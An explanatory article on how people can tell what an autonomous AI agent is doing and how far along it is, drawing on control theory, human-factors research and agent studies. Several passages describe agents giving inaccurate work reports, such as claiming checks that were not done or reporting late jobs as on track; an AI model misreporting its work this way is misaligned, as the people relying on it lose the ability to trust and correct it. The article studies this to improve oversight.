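# Observability of task state in autonomous agents: knowing what an agent is doing and how far along it is

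## Background: agents, tasks and the people who depend on them

An autonomous agent is a software system or robot that pursues a task over many steps and chooses its own actions. Many of the agents now in use are language models that use software tools to read files, run programs, search the web and send messages, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. The people who give such an agent work, or who wait for what it produces, need to know what it is doing and how much it still has to do. Observability of task state, a phrase that borrows from control theory, is the degree to which they can work this out from the available signals in time to use it. The task state is the set of facts about the agent's work on its task at a given moment: the goal as the agent interprets it, its current activity, the stage it has reached, anything it is waiting for, what it has done and what remains.

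### How an agent works

No definition of an agent is generally accepted. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. Anthropic's engineering post on how to build agents uses a narrower definition that distinguishes agents from workflows. In a workflow, a programmer sets the path that the model and its tools will follow, whereas an agent directs its own process and picks its own tools. An outside observer who has read the code of a six-step workflow knows what step four is and what comes after it. An agent decides its steps while it runs, so no such list exists beforehand, and any plan it writes at the start may change as soon as something unexpected happens.

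Agents run on a fairly simple loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, the software around the model, puts the user's request into a prompt along with standing instructions and a list of tools. The model responds with either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a message instead of another tool call. Bolin calls everything from the user's request to that message one turn, which may contain hundreds of tool calls. The trace is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results. *Knowledge as Code* (2026), a study of the coding agents that one developer used over nine months,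 calls it the trajectory and defines it as the log of every action and observation.

The closing message ends the loop and returns control to the user, but it doesn't always mean that the agent has finished the task. Bolin notes that it may be a follow-up question, in which case the agent may need an answer before it can go on. The message is also not usually the main product of the work, which for a coding agent is the code it has written or changed on the user's machine.

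The harness can also end a run or keep one going. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), a set of experiments with coding agents on robotics tasks, the harness limited each session to two hours and, for Anthropic's agent Claude Code, to at most 80 passes through the loop. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), the model frequently signalled that it was done, and each time the harness sent an automatic message telling it to continue. This kept agents running for tens of hours, but after a few hours they tended to become less active and often fell into idling loops, which hourly restarts helped to fix. An observer therefore can't assume that a running agent is making progress, or that one has finished when it goes quiet, since it may have hit a time limit.

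A prompt has to fit in the model's context window, the maximum amount of text the model can handle at once. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items that represents it. Bolin calls this compaction, and part of the shortened history is an encrypted item that the user cannot read. Agents also keep records that are easier to read. Codex gives the model a tool for writing and updating a plan, and the agents in *Is this machine playing?* used memory files to continue their work after the hourly restarts. The harness reminded them to update these files five minutes before each restart. At any moment, an agent can work only from what is in its prompt and what it looks up again.

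An agent can also start subagents, other agents that each work on part of the task in their own loop. Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues point out in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* that agents working together may have different roles, different privileges and access to different information. It is possible that none of them has all the information about the task. The agent that assigned the work relies on what its subagents report, much as a person relies on what the agent reports. Subagents also complicate counting agents. OpenAI's count of the agents its researchers were running at once in the summer of 2026 included subagents that no researcher had started directly.

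### How long the runs last

Most runs are short. Anthropic found that the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds in early 2026. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

Larger jobs take longer, but how much longer is hard to predict. In the preliminary experiments in *AgentTime* (2026), agents re-implemented existing programs. Claude Opus 4.8 took 85 minutes on average, with individual runs ranging from 10 to 177 minutes. GPT-5.5, working in Codex on the same kind of task, averaged 17.5 minutes. Watching a few of these runs would have given little indication of when the next one would end. Some runs are much longer. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes one of about 25 hours, in which the agent built a design tool from an empty repository. The post calls this an experiment,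 not a production rollout.

Many of the larger figures in circulation measure task difficulty or total agent work per day, rather than how long an agent spends on one task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns that this measures how hard the tasks are, and that the model may finish them much faster. Other figures add up everything one person's agents did in a day. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median OpenAI employee had Codex at work for a total of 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently been running about 71 hours of agent work a day, which is possible only with several agents working at once.

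The totals have kept rising. The news site Infobae covered OpenAI's report of 18 November in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). According to the article, each researcher at the company now runs the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent labour per calendar day, eleven times the level of May, and two thirds of them have four or more agents running at peak times. OpenAI is unusual in this respect, since roughly two thirds of Codex users outside the company never had two agents running at once in the June data of Johnston and colleagues. Even at OpenAI, a long task may well fail. Infobae reports an estimated success rate of 46% in October, up from 23% in March, on tasks worth two to four hours of human labour, though the company cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they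 delegate.

### Forty spreadsheets

Suppose an office keeps its accounts in a folder of spreadsheets and wants to move them into one database. At 13:00 someone asks an agent to convert every file, check that the database totals match the spreadsheet totals, and switch the team over to the database by 15:00. A colleague has to start testing the database at 15:00. She has never opened the folder and does not know how many files it contains.

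The agent's first tool call lists the folder, and the result shows forty files. That number is now in the trace, but the colleague won't know it unless the agent tells her or she checks. The agent opens a few of the files, writes a conversion script, runs it on one spreadsheet after another, compares the totals, and finally changes the setting that tells the team's programs where to find their data. If she gets a message at 14:00 that says only that the agent has converted twelve files, she cannot tell how much of the job is left.

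When people ask how the job is going, they conflate three things. The environment state is what is true in the folder and the database, regardless of what anyone thinks or writes about it. The agent's belief is what its prompt, plan and notes contain about the job, and therefore what it acts on. The word "belief" need not imply anything about a mind. The report is what the agent tells people. All three sometimes agree, but any two of them can differ.

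The environment and the agent's belief disagree if, say, the conversion script skips six files because their header row is in an unusual place, and exits without an error. The agent marks all forty as converted and tells the colleague so. Its report matches its own record, but the database holds only thirty-four. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar real case. A user complained of errors about missing database tables. The agent added a routine to set the tables up and said this ensured they would exist, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined the routine only when challenged, and found that the tables were still missing because it discarded every block of database commands that began with a comment, which all of them did.

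The agent's belief and its report disagree if it never compares the totals for the last ten files, has nothing in its record to suggest that it did, and writes in its closing message that it has checked all the totals and they match. If the totals do match, the message is right about the database but wrong about what the agent did, and a colleague who skips her own check because of it avoids a mistake only by luck.

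The report can differ from the environment even when nobody has made a mistake. At 14:20 the agent correctly reports that it has converted thirty files. Ten minutes later it has converted thirty-six, and its plan shows thirty-six, but the last message the colleague received still gives thirty.

When a colleague finds that an agent's report does not match the database, the mismatch alone does not show what went wrong. The agent may have been mistaken about its work, it may have understood its work correctly but reported it wrongly, or the report may be out of date. A report's accuracy is also separate from the task's success, since, as Yang and colleagues observe, an agent can describe an unfinished task accurately and a successful one inaccurately. They also note that developers seldom follow each action, so the report often becomes the main account of what the agent did. How reliable such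 reports are is an empirical question.

### Teammates and inspectors

The colleague is the agent's teammate in the limited sense that her work depends on the agent's. An auditor, whose work does not, can take as long as she likes to read the trace the following week and check whether the agent followed the company's rules. The colleague has to decide at 14:15 whether to call in her testers, ask the agent to do the most important files first, or postpone the test until tomorrow. The same facts would be useless for that decision if they reached her at 15:30, however complete they were.

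The dependence often runs in both directions, which researchers call interdependence. If the colleague corrects a figure in one of the old spreadsheets while the agent is comparing totals, the totals stop matching. If the database needs a password that only she has, the agent can't continue until she supplies it. Such halts are common. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for stopping in a sample of 500,000 completed Claude Code turns, and 12% of the stops were to request missing credentials or access, while 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches. When people interrupted Claude, 17% of the time it was because it was slow, hanging or doing too much. Presumably some of those users saw no sign of progress and had to guess whether the agent was stuck or just busy.

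Some products now support users who leave while an agent is working and return later. Claude Duet, an office agent that Anthropic opened as a research preview in October 2026, keeps working after the user closes the app. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App That Works for You*, a separate tab tracks the tasks in progress, the agent posts an update when it finishes a task or needs a decision, and only the user can mark a task complete. This last rule separates the agent's judgment that a task is finished from the user's confirmation.

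Researchers dispute whether "team" is the right word for people and machines working together, though people depend on the agents either way. Johnston and colleagues write of humans who oversee a team of agents. Bansal and colleagues are more guarded. They use "common ground" between a person and an agent to mean a working agreement about such things as the current state of the world, and they do not suggest that agents understand as humans do.

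She needs to know what the agent is doing and how far along it is. Bansal and colleagues list "What is the agent currently doing?" among their twelve challenges for communication between people and agents, and they add "Was the goal achieved?" for after the run. Their list has no separate entry for how much of the task remains, which is what she most wants to know at 14:15. Answering one of her questions doesn't answer the other. "Checking totals" could describe the agent at the first file or the fortieth, and "thirty-eight of forty converted" doesn't show that it has been waiting for a password since two o'clock.

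## What observability means

### Recovering the state from the outputs

The term "observability" comes from control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with keeping machines and processes in a desired condition. A system is observable if an observer can work out its internal state by watching its outputs for long enough. Kalman (1963) formalized the idea in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*. He defines the state as the least information about a system's past that is enough to predict how that past will affect its future. The state of a set of moving particles, for example, is their positions and momenta, regardless of how they acquired them. An output is any variable that an observer can measure directly. The state itself can't be measured directly, so the observer has to infer it from the outputs.

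Part of a system's state may never affect its outputs. One of Kalman's examples is a small electrical network with an inductor and a capacitor. Its state is the magnetic flux in the inductor and the charge on the capacitor, and its only output is the current flowing into the network. Kalman chooses the components so that this current depends only on the applied voltage and the difference between flux and charge. An engineer therefore can't learn their sum by measuring the current, however long the measurement lasts. Kalman calls a system completely observable if no choice of coordinates separates off a group of state variables that affects neither the outputs nor the other variables.

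Kalman gives a test for systems whose rules stay the same over time, and it needs only arithmetic. Suppose that, in a slower version of the spreadsheet job, the agent converts files at a steady rate. Three variables describe its state: the number of files done, *d*, the number it converts per hour, *r*, and the total, *T*. Each hour *d* grows by *r*, while *r* and *T* stay fixed. The colleague's screen shows only *d*. Kalman states the test for quantities that change continuously, but it works the same way for hourly readings. Each reading is a linear combination of the starting values of *d*, *r* and *T*, and their coefficients form a row.

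| Time of reading | What the screen shows | Row | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | *d* | (1, 0, 0) | 10 |
| One hour later | *d* + *r* | (1, 1, 0) | 20 |
| Two hours later | *d* + 2*r* | (1, 2, 0) | 30 |

In matrix notation, let *A* be the matrix that turns one hour's state into the next, with rows (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and let *C* = (1, 0, 0) pick out what the screen shows. The three rows in the table are then *C*, *CA* and *CA*², which together form the observability matrix. The rank of this matrix is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others. A system with three state variables is completely observable if the rank is 3. Here it is 2, because the last row is twice the middle row minus the first. Further readings don't raise the rank, because their rows are also combinations of the first two.

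Readings of 10, 20 and 30 therefore show the rate, ten files an hour, but not the total. The agent needs one more hour if there are 40 files and nine more if there are 120. Kalman, comparing his results with E. F. Moore's earlier work on finite automata, notes that two states are indistinguishable when the difference between them is unobservable. These two states differ by 80 in *T*, which has a zero in every row, so the readings cannot distinguish them. The colleague would learn which total was right only when the count stopped at 40 or passed it, which is too late to plan a test around.

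Now suppose the screen also shows the remainder, *T* − *d*. This adds the row (−1, 0, 1) at the start and (−1, −1, 1) an hour later, and the rank rises to 3. The colleague can work out the total from a first look at "10 done, 30 left" and the rate from a second look an hour later.

Rank alone doesn't determine whether a display is useful. If the screen showed only the number of files remaining, the rows would be (−1, 0, 1), (−1, −1, 1) and (−1, −2, 1), which again have rank 2. From readings of 30, 20 and 10, the colleague couldn't tell a job of 40 files from one of 400, but she would know that the agent should finish in an hour. She needs only the part of the state that bears on her decision, and a count of finished files doesn't provide it.

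The calculation also works only if she knows how the state changes. If the third count is 20 instead of 30, the agent isn't working at a steady rate, and the algebra no longer applies. The agent may have reached a difficult file, be waiting for a password, or have crashed, and the counts are the same in all these cases.

### What people working with machines need to see

Kalman's observer computes the state from every reading, but people who supervise machines often miss what is happening even with the readings in front of them. In *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman (1989, published in 1990) describes an airliner that was losing fuel from one wing while the autopilot corrected for the growing imbalance. The second officer noticed that one tank was dropping although he was feeding the engines from another, and he told the captain. The captain then saw for the first time that the control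 wheel had turned to the right. By this time, the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds out of balance.

The autopilot steers by moving the same wheel that the pilots use, so its corrections were visible to all three crew members. Norman later helped re-run the incident informally in a NASA simulator. The second officer again failed to notice the wheel, even though he had read the accident report. One informal session is weak evidence, but it suggests the original crew weren't unusually careless. In another of Norman's cases, from 1985, an engine on a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power, and the autopilot compensated until it reached its limit. The plane rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew regained control.

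Norman blamed such accidents on poor feedback, while many people at the time blamed too much automation. If the captain had handed control to the first officer instead of the autopilot, he argues, the first officer would probably have remarked that he was having to correct more and more, and the crew would have started looking for the cause. Norman concludes that people need "continual feedback about the state of the system", much as crew members keep each other informed while they work. Alarms are a poor substitute, because each goes off at a single threshold and too many of them become a nuisance. He also explains that designers leave feedback out because the automation works without it. A language-model agent's loop of tool calls also works when nobody knows what the agent is doing.

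Norman's term is feedback. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, use "observability" to mean that users can follow a machine's current activity and its next moves, and can judge both "relative to the state of the process". An activity means little without that context. "Checking totals" is good news at 14:30 if the agent has converted every file, but bad news if it has converted five and keeps rechecking them. Christoffersen and Woods pair observability with directability, users' ability to redirect the machine when they see a need to. If the colleague learns at 14:15 that the agent has left the most important files until last, she gains little unless she can change the order.

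*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014), a method for designing robots that work with people, defines observability as making "pertinent aspects of one's status" observable to others, along with one's knowledge of the team, the task and the environment. The definition is circular, but it adds some useful points. The paper treats what is "pertinent" as depending on who relies on whom for what. It also requires that the receiver be able to interpret the signals, so a robot that broadcasts its status in a form nobody understands is not observable. The requirement applies to people as well as robots, so in the spreadsheet job the agent needs to know that the colleague has just corrected a figure in one of the old files.

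Johnson and colleagues treat knowledge of the future as a separate property, predictability. An agent is predictable if other people can "reasonably rely on" its actions when planning their own. Christoffersen and Woods instead include what the machine will do next in observability. McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*, describe observability as transparency about what an automated partner is doing "relative to task progress" and call predictability a forward-looking extension of it. They also include the information sources and calculations behind a recommendation, which brings observability close to explaining a decision. Observability and predictability inevitably overlap, since people mostly want to know the present state in order to plan. But an observer can know that ten files remain without being able to predict which one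 the agent will convert next, or the reverse.

### Four conditions

Put together, the engineers' idea and the human-factors definitions give a working definition with four conditions. An agent's task state is observable to a particular person, for a particular decision, to the extent that:

1. the signal she receives varies with the state;
2. states that call for different decisions produce different signals;
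3. the signal reaches her while she can still act on it;
4. she can interpret it, given what she knows and the attention she can spare.

The second condition includes the first, since a signal that differs between the states that matter must also vary with the state. They are still worth listing separately because they have different remedies. Someone has to connect a signal to the work if it doesn't vary with the work at all, whereas a signal that tracks the work too coarsely needs more detail. Kalman's theory covers both conditions, but complete observability means telling every state from every other, which is more than a teammate needs. The theory also allows more time for observation than a teammate may have. In the worked example, the colleague needed two readings an hour apart to learn the rate. If the first reading comes at 14:00 and she has to decide at 14:15, an hourly display is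 too slow.

Four common signals show that a signal can meet some of the conditions without meeting others. A spinner, the turning icon that many programs display while they are busy, reaches the user at once and is easy for anyone to understand. At best, it shows whether a run is still going or has ended. It looks the same whether the agent is on the third file, on the thirty-eighth, or waiting for a password. If the user's device draws the animation without receiving updates from the agent, the spinner may keep turning after the agent has crashed.

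A heartbeat is a message that a program sends at fixed intervals to show that it is still running. If heartbeats arrive every thirty seconds and then stop, the colleague can tell within a minute that something has happened to the program or the connection. The silence is informative only because the heartbeats are normally regular. Norman describes a commuter aircraft that crashed on Cape Cod in 1979 after the captain became incapacitated while approaching to land. Airline rules required pilots to respond to each other's calls, and these responses would have worked much like a heartbeat. But this captain hardly ever responded even when he was well, so the first officer had little reason to find his silence strange.

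A regular heartbeat shows only that the agent is running. An agent idling in a loop, like those in *Is this machine playing?*, can have the same steady heartbeat as one converting files. If the harness instead sent a pulse each time a file passed its check, the colleague could count the pulses and work out the rate, though she still wouldn't know how many files there were to convert in total.

The full raw log (the agent's trace) has the opposite weakness. Almost any two states the colleague cares about would leave different entries in it, but she has only a few minutes to read what may be hundreds of tool calls, and she has never opened the folder. A developer who knows how the conversion script works could search the same log and find the answer almost immediately. At 14:15, the agent's state is therefore observable to the developer but, for practical purposes, not to the colleague. Even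 the developer may have to infer part of it, because the log has no entry for a file that the script silently skipped. Finding such a file requires comparing the folder listing with the output.

A progress bar driven by a timer is the most misleading of the four because, unlike a spinner, it makes the user think she has an estimate of progress when she doesn't. Suppose the bar fills up over two hours whatever the agent does. It is prompt and very easy to read, and on a good day it roughly matches the work, because the work also advances with time. But at 14:00 it is half full whether the agent has converted twenty files or none, and it keeps moving if the agent gets stuck. It would be a fair forecast for jobs that always took two hours, but the runs in *AgentTime* varied so widely that a timer would have been badly wrong for many of them.

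### Logs, metrics and traces

Observability has its own meaning in software engineering, which the software vendor Redwood describes as the ability to ask any question about a system and understand its internal state from the data it produces, namely "logs, metrics and traces". Logs are time-stamped records of events, metrics are repeatedly measured numbers, such as memory use, and a trace here records one request's path through the parts of a system that handle it. For an agent, the logs might contain every tool call with its time, the metrics might include the number of failed commands, and a trace could link a subagent's work to the agent that started it.

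Tools of this kind guarantee that data exist, but not that the colleague can interpret them or that they include the quantity she wants. A general-purpose tool doesn't collect the number of files remaining unless somebody has specified what counts as a file and where the list is. *Why you can’t buy an observability solution off the shelf* (Surfing Complexity, 2023), a blog post on running software systems, argues that besides the tools, an operator needs a model of the system, from its purpose through its subsystems down to individual lines of code, and displays that fit how people actually diagnose faults. Designing those displays requires a model of the operator.

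The post's example is a system that builds and tests a company's software. Suppose it starts its tests but fails to detect when they have finished. An operator should be able to start with the function that failed, testing, and trace it to the program or database that carries it out. According to the post, no vendor can supply the map needed to do this, because only engineers who know the system from the inside can draw it. It adds that the relevant research on how operators work goes back to the 1980s but is hardly known in the technology industry.

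A map is harder to draw for an agent than for a testing system. The engineers who build a testing system decide once how to divide its purpose into parts, and the map stays valid until they change the design. With an agent, the colleague knows the purpose, a correct database by 15:00, and the log contains the individual commands. But the division of the job into converting, checking and switching over exists only in whatever plan the agent is following on this run.

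Some software definitions of observability are based on interpretation rather than data. LeadDev, a publication for people who lead software teams, calls it "the property of some systems to be interpretable" and treats it as something systems do rather than something they have. This is much closer to the human-factors definition. Under it, a complete log that the colleague cannot follow would not make the agent observable to her.

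### Where the analogy with control theory breaks

Kalman could take the state variables of his network as given, because flux and charge describe it fully and its observability does not depend on the choice of coordinates. There are no agreed state variables for an agent's task. The spreadsheet job is an easy case because the files can be counted and their total is fixed. If the task were to find out why sales fell in March, it would be hard to say what *T* stood for, and each discovery could add to the remaining work.

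Taken literally, Kalman's definition of a state covers the agent's prompt, the model, and the files and systems the agent can reach. Together these contain more or less everything that affects what it will do next, apart from chance and whatever people do in the meantime. They may run to hundreds of thousands of words, and the colleague could read them all and still not know whether to call her testers. She wants a few facts relevant to her decision, and someone paying for the run would want different ones.

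The analogy also fails on the observer's side, because extra information can make it harder for a person to see what is going on. In the mathematics, an extra output can never lower the rank of the observability matrix. But a display with forty moving numbers may contain everything the colleague needs and still leave her worse informed than a display with two. Norman complains that automatic devices of his day presented either too little information or so much that it became an irritant, like a back-seat driver. Johnson and colleagues conclude that designers should aim for sufficient rather than maximum observability.

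The main difference from Kalman's network is that an agent writes some of its own outputs. The current in the network follows from the state by a fixed law, so an engineer who knows the law can calculate the state from the current. A language model writes the agent's status reports, and no fixed law connects them to the work. An agent that has compared all forty totals and one that stopped after thirty can both report that every total matches. Someone who reads only those reports can't tell the two states apart, just as someone who saw only the count couldn't tell the case with 40 files from the case with 120.

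Composed reports still have a great advantage, and they are close to what Norman wanted. He thought that any competent programmer could make an autopilot report a particular anomaly, such as an unusual amount of steering correction. In 1989 nobody knew how to build a machine that would notice anomalies in general and mention them naturally. A language model can comment on almost anything, and it can describe the state of the job in words that suit a colleague who has never seen the folder. This freedom makes its reports easy to interpret, but it also makes them less certain to match the actual state. The colleague can partly guard against this by comparing the agent's reports with a signal that the agent does not write, such as a count of converted files that the harness takes directly from the database.

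## Why a teammate needs to know

The colleague who is waiting for the forty spreadsheets could simply wait until 15:00 and see whether the database works. The case for telling her more beforehand depends on how her work and the agent's are connected. Feltovich, Bradshaw and colleagues (2008), in *Progress Appraisal as a Challenging Element of Coordination in Human and Machine*, make that case for mixed groups of people, software agents and robots. Reduced to its steps, the argument is:

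1. The parties' work is interdependent, so what one should do depends on what the other does.
2. Events disturb their plans.
3. To adjust to a disturbance, each party needs to know the state of the other's work.
4. That state often can't be seen from outside.
5. The agent must therefore make its state observable.

### From interdependence to observability

Feltovich and colleagues imagine two people who spend an afternoon on separate activities and plan to meet in the evening. If everything goes as expected, neither needs to know anything about the other's afternoon. If traffic or an emergency at home delays one of them, they have to update each other and change the plan.

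How much a teammate needs to know depends on the choices they have. In another of the paper's examples, Joe, a traveller, has agreed to share a rental car with a friend flying in from another city. Joe's flight leaves late, so he calls the friend. Because the delay is fairly short, the friend decides to eat at the airport and wait. If it had been long, they might have gone to the hotel separately. The friend could not have chosen between these options if Joe had said only that he was late.

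The third premise therefore holds only for disturbances that change what somebody else should do. If the agent's conversion script crashes and the agent repairs it within a minute, the colleague doesn't need to know. If the repair will take an hour, she may want to send her testers home. The disturbance can also start with her. If half the testers call in sick, she might prefer the agent to check fewer files more thoroughly, but she can't tell whether that is still possible unless she knows how far it has got.

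As for the fourth premise, people who work in the same room learn a lot about each other without asking, but an agent on a remote server gives no such clues. Feltovich and colleagues add that a machine may itself lack the information its partners need. It can have detailed access to its own internal functions and still not recognize what its current state implies for the future. They say this is why machines fail without warning or report trouble too late for anyone to correct it. A language-model agent has some advantage here over the machines of 2008, since it can at least infer that a missing password will delay the job.

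The conclusion is slightly too strong, because the premises show that the colleague needs a view of the agent's state, but not that the agent has to provide it by writing messages. The harness can count converted files without any message from the agent. But she couldn't learn from that count that the agent has understood "every file" to exclude last year's accounts, or that it plans to do the largest files last. To learn such things, she depends on the agent's plan or its messages.

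In 2004, some of the same researchers helped draw up a list of ten challenges for machine team players. The list is based on an agreement, usually unspoken, to work towards shared goals and prevent breakdowns in coordination. Anyone who intends to drop out of the joint work must signal it. For instance, a driver rushing somebody to hospital may turn on the emergency lights to warn other drivers that he will no longer behave predictably. The first challenge is for an agent to fulfil this agreement. The other nine are to model what the other participants intend and do, be predictable, accept redirection, make its status and intentions obvious, interpret other people's signals, negotiate goals, plan with others, help manage everyone's attention, and limit the effort that coordination takes.

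Making status and intentions obvious is only one item on the list, and some of the others conflict with it. For example, an agent that reports everything fails to limit the effort of working together, because every message takes time to read. But an agent that keeps changing its methods to suit the situation or the person needs to report more. It may do better work, but it is harder to predict, so its partners need to hear about the changes.

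### The duty to inform

The AI researchers Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque derived a duty to inform from what it means for agents to pursue a goal together. In their theory of joint intention, an agent with a goal of its own pursues it until it believes that it has achieved the goal, that the goal is impossible, or that the reason for the goal no longer holds. It can then drop the goal without telling anybody.

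If an agent drops a goal without telling its teammates, they may keep working toward it. Suppose an agent is converting files for a colleague's test, discovers at 13:30 that the database has no room for them, and quietly stops. The colleague still believes that the work is under way and spends the next hour and a half preparing for a test that can't happen. Cohen and Levesque therefore define a joint commitment so that one member's private discovery doesn't end it. A member who comes to believe that the goal is achieved, impossible or irrelevant may stop pursuing it, but then takes on the goal of making that status mutually believed. A belief is mutual when each member holds it, believes that the others hold it, believes that they believe that everyone holds it, and so on.

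Sending a message is therefore not quite enough. If the agent posts "no room in the database" to a channel that the colleague never reads, the two still lack a mutual belief about the status, and the agent has not met its new goal. She has the same duty to the agent. If the office decides at 13:45 to keep its spreadsheets after all, she or whoever assigned the job has to tell the agent, which would otherwise keep converting files that nobody wants.

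Feltovich and colleagues note that this general duty saved developers from writing a separate procedure for each kind of exception. *Integrating Joint Intention Theory, Belief Reasoning, and Communicative Action* describes an architecture built on the same idea. The programmer specifies the agent's individual and joint intentions, and communication should then arise as a by-product of the agent rationally pursuing them.

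However, the three conditions all concern the end of a goal, and the colleague's difficulty usually comes earlier. At 14:15, an agent that has converted five of forty files will probably miss the 15:00 deadline, but it may not yet believe that meeting it is impossible. Until it does, the theory doesn't require it to say anything, even though a warning would help her most then. In Feltovich and colleagues' broader scheme, a rule can require agents to tell the others about any help or obstacle that will affect their own performance or the team's.

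The duty also depends on what the agent believes. An agent whose script has silently skipped six files believes that it has achieved the goal, and it will tell her so. An agent that recognises the limits of its knowledge can do better. In a story from *R2 Where Are You?* (Johnson, Feltovich and Bradshaw, 2008), a household robot tells its owner that it can't verify whether it has turned off the water to the kitchen. He tries the tap and finds that the water is off. None of Cohen and Levesque's three conditions applied, because the robot didn't know whether it had achieved its goal, but it still told the owner what he needed to check.

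### Two people and seven robots

Feltovich and colleagues turned duties like these into explicit rules for a field exercise. A commander at a remote site, a lieutenant in the field and seven robots had to survey a port for underwater obstacles, explosives, damage to the piers and armed resistance. The robots were an aircraft, a boat, a highly mobile ground robot and four wheeled vehicles. During the survey, the team detected an intruder and had to seal off the area, search it and catch him.

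The rules ran on a framework called KAoS, which divides rules into authorisations and obligations. An authorisation permits or forbids an action, while an obligation requires an action or waives a requirement. One set of rules established the chain of command, and the others determined whom a robot had to notify and when.

| Recipient | When the robot must notify |
|---|---|
| Whoever requested the action | It accepts the request; the status of a continuing action changes; the action ends |
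| Its team leader | Somebody above the leader requests an action; the robot starts an action on its own initiative; such an action ends |
| Other participants in a joint task | The joint task ends |
| Other members of its team | The team abandons its goal |

Under these rules, an action ends when the robot completes it, aborts it or fails. The three recipients of individual notices need different information. The requester wants to know what happened to the request. The leader needs to know why a robot is doing something he didn't ask for, so if the commander takes over a robot that the lieutenant was directing, the robot has to tell the lieutenant. The peers need to know when they can stop working on a shared task.

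The rules also specify when a robot may stay silent. If a person is steering it by remote control, it need not acknowledge each command or report that it has carried it out, because the person can see it move. It also need not acknowledge a question before answering, because the answer shows that it received the question. Constant acknowledgements would only be annoying. The robot must still report when something goes wrong, so the operator can take silence in these cases to mean that nothing has.

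Most of what a software agent does would not qualify for this exemption. The colleague can't see a file being converted, so silence at 14:15 could mean anything from a finished job to a crash. Somebody else in the office assigned the job, so an agent that reports only to its requester would leave her uninformed, even though her plans depend on the outcome more than the requester's do. Under the robots' rules, she would be entitled to a notice only if the agent counted her as a participant in a joint task.

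The exercise showed that a team could put such rules into practice, but Feltovich and colleagues do not compare that team with one that worked without them. They also recognise that the rules are coarse. A robot could report that it had finished or given up, but not yet that it was struggling or delayed. The researchers wanted to add reports of this kind and were working on several examples.

### What a status report is worth

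A small calculation shows what the colleague gains from such a warning. Suppose the agent has a larger set of files to convert, and several testers are due to start work on the database at 17:00. In her experience, the agent finishes late on one such job in five. If it is late and she has made no other arrangements, the testers lose ten hours of work between them. At noon she can still prepare a fallback, such as a test on old data, which takes three hours and prevents the entire loss.

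Without a report, she must prepare for every job or for none. Preparing takes 3 hours each time, while waiting loses her 0.2 × 10 = 2.0 hours on average, so she waits. If the agent tells her truthfully at noon whether it will be late, she prepares only in the one case in five where she needs to, and her average loss falls to 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 hours.

If the agent reports half of the late jobs as "on track", she prepares only for the other half and loses 0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.3 hours.

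| What the agent reports at noon | Late, fallback ready | Late, no fallback | Average cost per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 20% | 2.0 hours |
| Always the truth | 20% | 0% | 0.6 hours |
| "On track" for half the late jobs | 10% | 10% | 1.3 hours |

A true report therefore saves her 1.4 hours per job, and the partly false one saves 0.7. In general, let *p* be the probability that the agent is late, *L* the hours she loses if she is unprepared, *c* the hours she loses if she uses the fallback, and *m* the share of late jobs that the agent reports as on track. With reports, she loses an average of *p*[(1 − *m*)*c* + *mL*] hours per job. If *m* reaches 1, the agent always reports that it is on track, and she again loses an average of 2.0 hours.

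False alarms also waste her time. If the agent warns her about every late job but also about a quarter of the jobs it finishes on time, she prepares needlessly for 20% of all jobs. That adds 0.6 hours and brings the total to 1.2 hours, almost as bad as when the agent fails to report half the delays.

She can also work out how much time a check is worth. If the agent conceals half its late jobs, it reports "on track" for 90% of all jobs, including the 10% that are concealed delays. A job reported as "on track" therefore has a one in nine chance of being late. Finding out in time would save her seven hours, the difference between the loss and the fallback, so a reliable check is worth up to 7/9 of an hour, or about 47 minutes. If the agent's reports were always true, she would gain nothing by checking them.

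The time saved depends on when the report arrives. Even a truthful warning at 16:30 is useless if she can no longer arrange the fallback, and she again loses an average of 2.0 hours. Feltovich and colleagues likewise note that information in general may lose all its value once the time to use it has passed.

The time a report saves also depends on how uncertain she was to begin with. A true report saves the most, 2.1 hours, when *p* equals *c*/*L*, here 0.3, because waiting and preparing would then lose her the same amount of time on average. If the agent is late on nine jobs in ten, she would prepare for every job anyway, and the report saves only 0.3 hours. If it is late on one in a hundred, the report saves 0.07 hours, or about four minutes, and reading it might take nearly as long.

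### Objections to the premises

OpenAI's own success rates show that agents are still some way from being reliable enough on long tasks to go unmonitored. The last figure does suggest an objection to the second premise, though, because nobody would have to follow the progress of an agent that was reliable enough. Feltovich and colleagues accept part of this objection, writing that there might be little need to monitor the progress of joint work in a completely predictable world.

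Reliability also doesn't transfer automatically from one job to another. Bradshaw, Dignum and colleagues argue that autonomy results from the interaction between a system, its task and the situation, and is not a property of the system itself. Even the simplest machine can work autonomously if its task is narrow enough, but no machine or person can do so in every situation. An agent that has converted a hundred tidy folders without delay may still get stuck on the first one that needs passwords.

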